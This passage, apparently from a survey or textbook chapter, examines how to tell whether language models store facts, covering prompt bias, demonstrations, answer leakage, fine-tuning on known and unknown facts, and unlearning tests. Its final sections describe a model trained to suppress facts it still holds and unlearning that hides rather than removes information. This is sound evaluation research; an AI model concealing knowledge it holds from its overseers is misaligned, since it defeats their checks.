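| Manual | 5.2% | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| LPAQA | 6.4% | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5% | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
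| OptiPrompt | 16.5% | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

On LAMA, the correction reduced OptiPrompt's lead over the manual prompts from 12.6 points to 1.7. On BERT-large, OptiPrompt kept a lead of 6.4 points. Xu and colleagues concluded that the more complex prompts' scores come mainly from overfitting, with OptiPrompt as a partial exception.

The gains on WIKI-UNI suggest that a prompt's preference can suppress facts BERT holds. However, the correction pushes BERT away from common answers, which can raise its score on a test without common answers even when it is guessing. On LAMA, the correction can remove correct answers that BERT had stored. Xu and colleagues found that the prompt had favoured up to about 90% of the correct answers that the correction made wrong. We would expect this whether BERT had guessed those answers or recalled them.

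With manual prompts, subtracting the prompt's preference lowered Llama 2 7B's score on LAMA from 51.9% to 48.4% and raised its score on WIKI-UNI from 27.5% to 31.9%. A plausible explanation for the remaining 16.5-point gap is that WIKI-UNI's facts are harder, although names in LAMA that hint at the answers or an incomplete correction could also contribute.

Other methods estimate the preference differently. Youssef and colleagues describe one that keeps the subject and object but changes the relation, and compares the object's probability under the right relation and a wrong one. This could help in cases like *work location*, where BERT may only associate a person with a city. *RBCorr* (2026) corrects a model's log probabilities on questions with a fixed set of responses. It reduced bias while maintaining or improving accuracy, but the log probabilities depended heavily on the model, dataset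 and prompt format, so a correction estimated in one setting may not transfer to another.

Wang and colleagues apply the correction while training the prompt. Their method, MeCoD, adds two terms to the loss. One evens out the probabilities of the likely answers when the subject is hidden, and the other pushes BERT away from favoured wrong answers when the subject is present. They measured evenness by the entropy of the ten highest-scoring answers, which is at most about 2.3.

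| Prompts (BERT-base) | Evenness with the subject hidden | Accuracy on LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 2.08 | 29.6% |
| P-tuning | 1.75 | 49.4% |
| P-tuning with MeCoD | 2.14 | 50.4% |

Prompts trained with MeCoD scored 20.8 points higher than the manual prompts, even though they were less biased by this measure. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that better prompts score higher only because the answers they favour without a subject match the distribution of answers in the test. The higher score doesn't show that the extra correct answers were recalled, because the prompts could still have learned cues about the answer's type and links between names and answers. MeCoD also trains the prompt to be unbiased on the same input used to measure bias, so the prompt may still favour common answers when a real subject is present.

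Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used prompt bias to sort individual answers instead of correcting them. They counted an answer as exact recall only if it was correct, stayed among the model's top three across at least five paraphrases, and concerned a subject with enough Wikipedia page views to be well known. The answer also had to show no sign of coming from prompt bias or a clue in the subject's name. They then examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on prompt bias or name clues, and that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts because their subjects were too obscure.

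## Examples and passages placed in the prompt

A prompt can give a model information without changing its weights. Suppose a tester writes "John Donne was born in London" before "Dante was born in ___". The added sentence is a demonstration, a solved example included with the question. It indicates that the blank needs a city, whereas the question alone would also allow "Italy" or "1265". Ten such sentences would also suggest which cities are common answers. A tester could even add a passage about Dante, which may contain the answer, "Florence".

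### Ten examples without the answer

In the study that introduced WIKI-UNI, Cao and colleagues also tested demonstrations on BERT-large. For each LAMA question, they placed ten random facts of the same relation before the manual prompt, excluding any whose object was the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. The examples corrected BERT's answer for 11.81% of the facts and made a correct answer wrong for 5.94%.

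To find out what the examples had contributed, they assigned each relation an answer type, the narrowest Wikidata category that covered more than 80% of its answers. They found this category by tracing the answers up through Wikidata's hierarchy, in which Chicago is a big city and a big city is a city. They could then check whether BERT had at least named the right type of thing. These are some of the relations that gained most.

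| Relation | Gain in correct answers | Gain in answers of the right type | Corrected answers that also changed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 43.4 points | 84.2 points | 100% |
| Position held | 36.9 points | 80.3 points | 91.2% |
| Work location | 26.1 points | 70.6 points | 85.0% |
| Employer | 12.0 points | 99.2 points | 100% |
| Continent | 10.9 points | 51.2 points | 96.9% |

The *employer* result is the most informative. Adding examples took BERT from almost never naming a business to almost always naming one, but its accuracy rose by only 12 percentage points.

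Cao and colleagues then measured the correct answer's *rank within type*, its position among candidates of the same type. For a birthplace, this is the correct city's position among the cities in BERT's ranked list of words. The examples raised this rank in 33.05% of cases, left it unchanged in 35.47% and lowered it in 31.47%.

Accuracy can rise while the rank within type stays the same, as this invented example shows. Ugo Tarelli was born in Turin, and BERT gives these probabilities for the blank in "Ugo Tarelli was born in ___".

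| Candidate | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 20% | 2% |
| Italy | 15% | 3% |
| Turin | 12% | 36% |
| Rome | 9% | 27% |
| Milan | 6% | 18% |

With examples in the prompt, BERT's answer for Tarelli's birthplace changes from "1931" to "Turin", so the fact scores 1 instead of 0. The examples made every city exactly three times as probable, and Turin, which was already the most probable city, now ranks above the year and the country. They added no information about Tarelli. If he had been born in Rome, the score would have stayed at 0, because Rome ranked second among the cities both with and without the examples.

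Cao and colleagues concluded that examples in the prompt help BERT recognise the type of answer but do little to help it choose among answers of that type. A result from Xu and colleagues supports this. When they restricted BERT-base to answers of the right type, its score with manual prompts rose by about as much as BERT-large's did with ten examples.

Although the shares of rises and falls were nearly equal, the examples may have helped BERT recall some facts and disrupted its recall of others. Counting rises and falls also gives a move from 300th place to 200th the same weight as a move from second to first. Cao and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging the reciprocal of the rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second, so that the top places matter most. The average rose only from 0.491 to 0.494.

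### Does the type belong to the question?

Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, treat demonstrations as a way to clarify a question. If someone asks which team Manuel Neuer plays for, both "Bayern Munich" and "Germany" are reasonable answers. Adding that Ronaldo plays for Portugal shows that the question is about national teams.

Several of LAMA's templates leave the expected answer unclear, including "X is located in ___" for continents. The template for *religion* fits "Christian", but the triple has "Christianity". Adolphs and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt helped most on such ambiguous relations. On *capital of*, where the template was already clear, five examples lowered BERT-large's score by 8.6 points.

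Newer models also fail because of the form of the prompt or the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, describe how a model may complete "The capital of X is" correctly but fail after "The capital of X:". *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the fault was in the answer's format or length, and a prompt with four examples recovered 90.0% of the correct answers. The examples probably did not teach the model these answers, since it had given them before fine-tuning.

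A type cue arguably teaches the model something, because it makes lucky guesses more likely. A model that picks at random from 21,000 tokens will almost never name the right continent. Once it has learned from the cue that the answers are continents, it will be right about one time in seven, even if its weights hold no information about the place.

Some cues also give the model information that isn't in the question. Cao and colleagues' procedure gave *position held* the type "religious servant" because most of LAMA's answers for that relation are religious offices, though the phrase "position held" also covers senators and judges. If the examples before a question are all bishops and cardinals, they reveal what kind of answer is common in this particular test.

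It seems reasonable to count the answer's type as part of the question when it follows from the relation's meaning, as "city" nearly does for *capital*. When the type reflects only which facts the testers collected, supplying it is closer to teaching. Testers can avoid much of the dispute by scoring the correct answer only against others of the same type, both with and without examples. Naming the right type then gets no credit, and it's easy to calculate how often a random guess would succeed.

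### Examples that include the answer

Adolphs and colleagues allowed the correct answer to appear in their examples. One of their test questions was "Rodmarton is a ___", about a village in south-west England. BERT-large initially ranked "farmer" first and "businessman" second. After an example about an airport, it ranked "town" first at 16.9% and "village" second at 14.7%. After "Nantmor is a village", it gave "village" a probability of 75.5%.

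They took BERT's response to the airport example as proof that it had learned what kind of thing Rodmarton was. BERT may instead have based its response on the ending "-ton", which is common in English place names. The Nantmor example is even weaker evidence, because BERT could have copied the answer.

With ten random examples per question, BERT-large's score rose from 32.5% to 42.1%. With ten "close" examples, whose subjects had vectors similar to the test subject's, it reached 44.8%. Close examples may clarify the question further, but their subjects are also more likely to share an answer with the test subject.

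The gains differ sharply from Cao and colleagues' on three relations where one answer covers more than half of the facts.

| Relation (BERT-large) | Gain with the answer excluded, ten examples | Gain with the answer allowed, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 33.2 points | 70.0 points |
| Continent | 10.9 points | 55.8 points |
| Genre | 10 points or less | 54.5 points |

Jazz is the answer to about 55% of the *genre* questions, so five random examples would include it about 98% of the time. The gain of 54.5 points is almost exactly what BERT would get by answering "jazz" every time. Adolphs and colleagues' average gain from random examples was 3.7 points higher than Cao and colleagues', and these three relations account for roughly three of those points. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different numbers of examples.

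Excluding the answer creates a bias in the opposite direction. None of the ten examples can mention Antarctica when it is the correct continent, but most of them will when the answer is Europe. The most frequent object in the examples is therefore always wrong. As a result, Cao and colleagues' gain on *continent* probably understates how much a pure type cue would help, while Adolphs and colleagues' gain overstates it.

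### Passages that state or imply the answer

A passage can supply the answer more directly. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) placed passages before LAMA questions to see whether BERT-large could use outside text without further training.

| Passage before the question | T-REx facts | Dates of birth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 1.4% |
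| Wikipedia snippet supplied with the fact | 62.6% | 98.1% |
| First paragraph from a search system | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Five sentences written by another language model | 31.1% | 1.4% |
| Snippet for another subject with a different answer | 31.8% | 1.4% |

BERT gave 98.1% of the birth dates correctly with a passage in the prompt but only 1.4% without one, so it must have taken nearly all of them from the text. This is *explicit answer leakage*, in which the prompt itself contains the answer. It would make the score useless as a measure of the facts stored in the weights, though it was not a flaw in a study of reading.

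Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the search system's paragraphs and split the facts by whether the paragraph contained the answer. For the 45.30% of facts where it did, BERT-large's score rose from 34.83% to 64.13%. For the rest, the score fell from 25.37% to 23.26%.

Petroni and colleagues found that paragraphs without the answer corrected BERT's output for 3.2% of all T-REx facts and made it wrong for 3.9%. Related text can help the model narrow down the answer or mislead it, and the average loss of about two points does not show these separate effects.

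Cao and colleagues next hid the answer wherever it occurred in a paragraph. BERT's overall score was 35.66%, compared with 41.44% when the answer was visible and 30.36% with no paragraph at all. Almost half of the gain from adding the paragraph remained. To explain this, they checked whether BERT could fill in the hidden word from the rest of the paragraph. The masked paragraphs raised accuracy by 21.24 points where it could and by 6.99 points where it couldn't.

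*Implicit answer leakage* occurs when the text no longer contains the answer but still gives enough evidence to work it out. For example, a sentence that describes Dante as a poet from "the capital of Tuscany" would leak the answer "Florence".

But BERT can also fill in a hidden word from memory, since these paragraphs come from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text. A paragraph that says only that Dante was an Italian poet born in a hidden place gives little more evidence than the probe's own prompt. BERT might still restore "Florence" because its weights store the fact and the familiar wording helps retrieve it. BERT also scored higher on the reconstructable facts without any paragraph, at 39.58% against 28.84% for the others, as we would expect if it had stored more of them. So the gain of 21.24 points probably comes from both leakage and elicitation.

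One way to test whether BERT recalls the answer or infers it from the paragraph would be to replace Dante's name with an invented one in both the paragraph and the question. If BERT still answers "Florence", the other words are enough to produce the answer. If it doesn't, BERT probably used stored information about Dante, although it could instead have used a clue in his name.

Recall is hard to tell from reading even when the model's training text is known. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares a model's answers to the question alone with its answers after it is also given a passage from its pretraining data. The passage contains the answer, so a higher score could mean that the passage helped the model recall the fact or that the model took the answer from the passage.

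### Do the examples need to be true?

Generative models, which produce text one token at a time, can often pick up a task from a list of examples. If the examples work by teaching the model which answer goes with which input, the model should perform much worse when the answers in them are wrong.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models of up to 175 billion weights on 26 datasets, using each model in two ways. They placed 16 examples before each question and replaced the examples' correct labels with labels drawn at random from the possible ones. Accuracy usually fell by no more than five points, and on average by 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice. Using random English words as labels lowered accuracy more, typically by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Accuracy seemed to depend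 much more on showing which labels were possible than on showing which label was right.

This resembles Cao and colleagues' result with types, but it doesn't carry over directly to facts. Min and colleagues' tasks included judging the sentiment of a sentence, where the question itself contains the evidence for the answer, unlike a question about someone's birth year. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) makes this distinction, separating datasets from Min and colleagues from questions that depend on the model's stored knowledge, such as those about countries and their capitals.

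To test models for facts, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, left out the relation's wording and gave the model only subject-answer pairs, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", usually with 50 pairs before the test subject. They argued that this avoids hidden hints in a template. For example, "X is elected ___" rules out unelected positions such as professor.

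Across 12 relations, four open models gave the correct answer for 61% of facts when prompted with the lists of pairs, compared with 45% for prompts written by people. When the models had to choose between the correct answer and 99 others from the same relation, the scores were 78% and 71%. Giving both methods the same options cut the lead from 16 points to seven, so much of it probably came from showing the models what an answer looks like. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining lead to the models understanding the question better. That is plausible, but a list of 50 answers also shows which answers are common, which can hint at the correct one.

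They then altered a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years in a prompt for Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Replacing 40 of the laureates with invented people and years hardly affected the probabilities the model assigned to the correct years nearby, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong years lowered those probabilities considerably.

The model also gave the invented people's birth years a probability close to zero, even after many true pairs, so it had not learned from the list how to work out a birth year. This is good evidence that its high probabilities for real laureates came from its weights, although birth years are an easy case because one person's year is little help in predicting another's.

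False examples may cause errors by obscuring which fact the prompt asks for. After four correct pairs of names and birth years, Llama 2 7B correctly gave 1939 for the physicist Peter Grünberg. When three of the four years were wrong, it answered 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. The model may have stored both facts but failed to identify which one the list called for. When the prompt used full sentences ending in "was born in", the model gave 1939 even after false examples, presumably because the wording made the relation clear.

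True examples can also differ in how familiar they are to the model. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (*Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, 2023) sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then used them as demonstrations. Their abstract says unfamiliar examples lower performance, but neither kind was consistently better in their results. On one set of questions with several correct answers, Llama 2 13B scored 18.3 with familiar examples and 17.2 with unfamiliar ones. On another, it scored 9.8 with familiar examples and 10.9 with unfamiliar ones. Examples the model could half answer usually did best, by small margins.

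In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use "The capital of Germany is ___" to illustrate the effects of true, false and irrelevant text. They report the change in the logit for "Berlin", the raw score that a model turns into a probability.

| Sentence before the question | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
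| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A rise of 1.8 makes "Berlin" about six times as probable relative to any answer whose logit stays the same. The sentence about France has this effect even though it doesn't mention Germany. The longer sentence about computers does almost as much harm as the false claim about Munich. These figures come from a single question, so they show what effects are possible but not how large they usually are.

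Even correct and relevant examples can lower a score. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), some models did worse on a sentiment test when given correctly labelled but unusually worded examples than when given none. The tasks didn't involve recalling facts, but the result suggests that a wrong answer after true examples doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact.

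### A control for demonstrations

These findings suggest a way to test whether examples elicit facts or supply answers. For birthplaces, it could work as follows:

1. Ask each question alone, then again after neutral sentences about as long as the examples will be.
2. Add true examples that exclude the correct answer and any obvious hint of it, such as "Florentine" for Florence. Use each remaining city only once, so that none looks like a common answer.
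3. Rank the correct city against other cities only.
4. Repeat with several sets of examples, including some whose people have nothing in common with the test subject.
5. Swap the cities among the examples. "John Donne was born in London" and "Petrarch was born in Arezzo" become "John Donne was born in Arezzo" and "Petrarch was born in London".
6. Put the same examples before questions about invented people.

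The neutral sentences matter because adding even irrelevant text to the prompt can change a model's answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), examples of truthful answers made a model's responses more honest, but so did random chat responses. The study measured honesty rather than recall, but without the random chat, a tester might have credited the content of the examples. Since neutral text can also make answers worse, as the sentence about computers did, the tester needs the question alone as a second baseline.

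When a test limits the answer options, interpreting its scores requires knowing the chance level. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), small models that could rarely produce certain facts still chose the correct answer over a random wrong one at least 50% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the models' weights favour the right answer. But with two options, guessing would also be right about 50% of the time, so only results clearly above that level support the claim.

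Swapping the cities makes the links between people and places false but keeps the names, cities, format and frequency of each answer the same. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) also alters examples step by step, in tests on Google's Gemma-2 2B. One version replaces the countries and capitals in the examples with other correct pairs, which changes the content but preserves the relation.

If true and swapped examples raise the score equally, the gain came from something the two sets share, such as the type cue, and not from the true links. If only the true examples raise it, they may have clarified the relation or revealed a pattern, such as people with Italian names tending to come from Italian cities. A tester can check for such a pattern by using only English people in the examples for Dante. If swapped examples push the score below that of the question alone, they are probably suppressing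 answers the model could otherwise give, as with Grünberg's birth year. This suppression lasts only while the false examples are in the prompt, unlike the effects of training the model on wrong facts.

Questions about invented people show how the model answers when it has nothing to recall. If it answers "Florence" for most invented Italians, the same answer for Dante is weak evidence of recall, even though "Florence" appears in none of the examples.

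## Light fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

Light fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it affects the answers to every later question, whereas examples in a prompt affect answers only while they are there. Fine-tuning can also absorb much more information from the training facts, because it adjusts every weight in the model rather than a few thousand numbers in a prompt.

A fine-tuned model can improve on a test for several reasons. It may have learned the question format, for example that "Where was Dante born?" should be answered with only the name of a city. It may have learned which answers are common, or which names tend to go with which answers. It may also have learned the training facts themselves, which helps if the test asks for the same facts in other words. Learning the format mostly helps a model produce facts it already holds, whereas learning the other things can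 give it answers it didn't already hold. Their effect can be large, since a network that started with random weights answered 21.0% of LAMA correctly after fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuned probes and repeated questions

Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021), in *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, compared optimized prompts with the simpler method of continuing BERT's fill-in-the-blank training on a small set of facts from a knowledge base. The fine-tuned model beat all the optimized prompts they tested and needed fewer training facts. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning had beaten OptiPrompt by only about a point on BERT-base.

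Fichtel and colleagues also trained on only some of the relations and found that the model still did well at producing facts. A gain on untrained relations is better evidence of elicitation than the overall score, because learning that many people in the training data speak French doesn't reveal which record labels are common.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) had already fine-tuned a much larger model on ordinary questions. The model was T5, a text generator from Google with up to 11 billion weights. They trained it on tens of thousands of questions and answers, then tested it on new questions without giving it any documents, a task they called closed-book question answering. The largest version scored 50.1% on the quiz questions of TriviaQA. Extra pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates hidden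 raised this to 60.5%.

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) then checked how new the test questions were in three benchmarks, including TriviaQA. Between 60 and 70% of the test answers also occurred as answers in the training data. About 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate there, often a paraphrase that removing exact copies would have missed.

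They split the scores accordingly. These are the results on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion weights, with extra pretraining | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART, a smaller text-generating model | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
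| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

BART scored about the same as a program that only looks up similar questions, and it answered almost no new questions correctly. Its 26.5% score is therefore very weak evidence that it stored facts in pretraining. T5's 9.4% score on entirely new questions is better evidence. T5 may also have known many of the facts in the repeated questions before fine-tuning, but we can't tell from its answers to those questions.

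### Sorting facts by whether the model already knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of fine-tuning a model on facts that were familiar or unfamiliar to it. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model not yet trained to follow instructions, and questions made from Wikidata triples in 12 relations.

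Before any fine-tuning, they put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same relation. For each prompt, they recorded one *greedy* answer, for which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, slightly sharpened to favour likely tokens. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

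| Category | Greedy answers | Randomly drawn answers | Share of 81,700 questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Any | 23.9% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Any | 25.3% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never correct | At least one correct | 16.9% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
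| Unknown | Never correct | None correct | 33.9% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A model may get weakly known facts right by guessing, though Gekhman and colleagues took any correct answer to mean that the model has some association with the fact. "Journalist" is a common occupation, so one correct answer among 160 random draws could easily be a guess. For the type of music an artist plays, only 3% of the questions were highly known, but 74% fell into one of the three known categories. Repeatedly naming popular genres would produce a similar pattern, even if the model had little knowledge of most of the artists.

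The unknown category is more reliable. The model never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, whatever the researchers trained it on. This suggests that fine-tuning on other facts taught it few new answers. But the sorting had already excluded easily guessed facts, because common answers would probably have turned up among the 170 attempts. So the low figure doesn't show that fine-tuning would teach equally little on a test like LAMA, where common answers cover many of the facts.

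To prevent overlap, they removed 2.1% of the training questions and reported that the remaining training set shared no subjects or objects with the test set. The claim about objects is hard to believe, because almost 8,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions ask which country something is in, and there are too few countries to keep the answers separate without removing far more questions. The model could probably still learn which answers were common.

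### How quickly it learned them, and what that did to other facts

Every training set had 6,142 questions, but the share of unknown facts varied. The researchers compared two stopping points. The first was when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. The second was after 50 passes, when the model answered every training question correctly.

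The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it gave the right answer for most of the known training facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

Speed alone is weak evidence of whether a model already knew a particular fact. A model may learn a new fact quickly if its answer is common, and it may be slow to produce a stored fact if it gives a wrong answer much higher probability. Across thousands of facts, though, the difference in speed supports the view that light fine-tuning elicits stored facts more than it teaches new ones, at least if it stops early.

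The unknown facts also lowered accuracy on the test questions. With half of the training facts unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. To test whether the unknown facts caused the fall, the researchers removed them and trained on the known facts alone. This made almost no difference at the early stopping point, so the unknown facts had been harmless until then. After 50 passes, the model trained without them was more accurate, and its accuracy had hardly dropped since the early stopping point.

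They summarised the results from all the training sets with a linear equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model answers correctly, and U is the corresponding fraction for unknown facts. By this equation, a model that has learned a training set of only known facts scores about 44.2% on the test, and one that has learned a training set of only unknown facts scores about 28.6%. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

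For seven relations that were not in the training data, the corresponding figures were +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown facts. Learning unfamiliar facts about where places are can therefore lower accuracy on questions about who founded an organisation. The 3.2 gain is useful evidence of elicitation because it can't come from learning the usual answers to the tested relation. It is less than half the 7.3 gain for relations in the training data. Part of the difference could come from type cues, common answers or clues in names, although the two sets of relations may also differ in difficulty.

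The researchers then trained the model on one category at a time. The first figure in each cell is accuracy at the early stopping point, and the second is accuracy after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% / 40.0% | 98.7% / 98.4% | 60.1% / 58.8% | 0.6% / 0.7% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% / 43.2% | 98.4% / 97.5% | 69.9% / 68.2% | 1.0% / 1.3% |
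| Weakly known | 39.2% / 35.4% | 95.0% / 73.5% | 59.2% / 55.8% | 0.4% / 2.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% / 25.8% | 95.6% / 55.8% | 52.9% / 36.6% | 0.6% / 3.2% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% / 41.8% | 98.0% / 95.5% | 67.6% / 61.7% | 1.8% / 2.5% |

The best training facts were those the model got right only some of the time. Training on these maybe-known facts instead of highly known ones raised accuracy on the maybe-known test facts by almost ten points. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such examples teach the model to make better use of facts it is less certain about. But the two training sets probably also differed in which answers were common, and the maybe-known set may have matched those test facts better.

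Long training on unknown facts did the most damage. Afterwards, the model got 44% of the highly known test facts wrong, though it had answered them all correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. A tester who saw only the final score would badly underestimate what the original model knew.

One possible reason is that the model learned to avoid its first-choice answers, which had been wrong for every question in the weakly known and unknown training sets. This would explain why, after long training on these sets, it did slightly better on unknown test facts and much worse on highly known ones. The results also fit the explanation Gekhman and colleagues give for the errors, which is that the model learned to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support.

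They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43.0% when trained on the real answers. The model must have declined some questions it could otherwise have answered correctly, and a probe that counts refusals as errors would miss those facts.

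### Training a model only on what it can recall

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to training assistants in *Stick to What You Know*. They rewrote training responses to contain only claims the model could already recall. They worked mainly with Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion weights, and 3,468 prompts with human-written responses.

Their method has a second language model split each response into separate claims and write five questions about every factual claim. The original model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. By this rule, 79.4% of the factual claims were known. The second model then removes the unknown claims and rewrites the response, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

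To test whether the known claims mattered, they varied what share of the factual claims in the training responses were known, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
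|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training on known claims alone made the biographies more accurate but greatly reduced the number of true claims. The models produced about 9.4, 8.8 and 7.4 supported claims per biography they agreed to write. The first model's small lead may only mean that it refused to write about the more obscure people.

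Becker and colleagues attribute their method's higher scores to a more cautious way of responding, so these results don't show that the model recalled more. One of their measures counts every refusal as fully supported, and by that measure the first model scored 69.9% and the second 38.7%. The training responses also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last. Fine-tuning can therefore change a score by changing how often the model answers, even if its stored facts stay the same.

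Neither study shows whether the facts a fine-tuned model gets wrong are still in its weights. Gekhman and colleagues counted hidden and forgotten facts together. Becker and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kaplan and others that attributes the errors to forgetting, in which new facts interfere with how the model represents old ones.

### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

A test designed for *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model, can help separate facts a model stores but does not state from facts it lacks. After unlearning, a model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information, or it may only have learned not to produce it.

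Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed this fact, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those of a model that had originally learned 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, Y for the answer and I for mutual information. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they estimate it as follows:

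1. Collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, and split them at random into a training set T and a test set V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
3. Fine-tune the model on T.
4. Test it on V.

The researchers chose the facts to satisfy the independence assumption, which does not hold in LAMA. Fine-tuning on T can therefore only remove whatever was keeping the model from giving the answers to V.

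One of their sets contains questions about the years of twentieth-century events. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man to 1980. Each question has four options, often close together, such as 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 for the king, so a rough sense of history isn't much help either. For another set, they used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and put different subjects in T and V. For a third, they invented people with random years of birth and first had to teach the model these facts.

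They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The first trains the model to make the targeted text less probable while preserving its performance on other text. The second disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes the targeted text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. T had 628 facts and V had 157.

Deeb and Roger measured the result with a recovery rate:

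recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model on V after the same fine-tuning

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every unlearning method that kept the model's other abilities largely intact. These methods had therefore hidden most of the information instead of removing it.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%. But the original is 55 points above chance and the unlearned model is 45.4 points above, so only about 83% of the accuracy above chance came back, though this difference doesn't change the conclusion.

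### What recovery and failure to recover show

Recovery is good evidence that the facts were still in the weights, provided that T doesn't help with V. Deeb and Roger checked this for the invented birthdays by taking a model that had never learned any of them and fine-tuning it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%. This is slightly above chance, but they picked the best result from six learning rates and six passes through the data, which tends to raise the score. They also estimated that random variation could shift a score by about 5.5 points.

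They couldn't run the same check on the historical years, because any model able to read the questions has probably already learned many of the dates. The case for independence there depends on which facts were chosen. The case is weaker for MMLU, because fine-tuning on one subject could improve a model's general skill at exam questions.

Failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone. For the invented birthdays, two of the unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never learned the birthdays would get about the same rate. The methods may have erased the birthdays, which the model had learned only in a short round of fine-tuning. Or they may have hidden each birthday in a way that training on the others doesn't undo. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts hidden separately, for example in different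 layers.

They looked at this possibility by building a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays while still giving others. The first half stayed fixed during this step, so the information had to still be there. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on T brought it back to 83%. The test therefore worked even when the model suppressed only some of the birthdays, but it missed some of the information in the weights.

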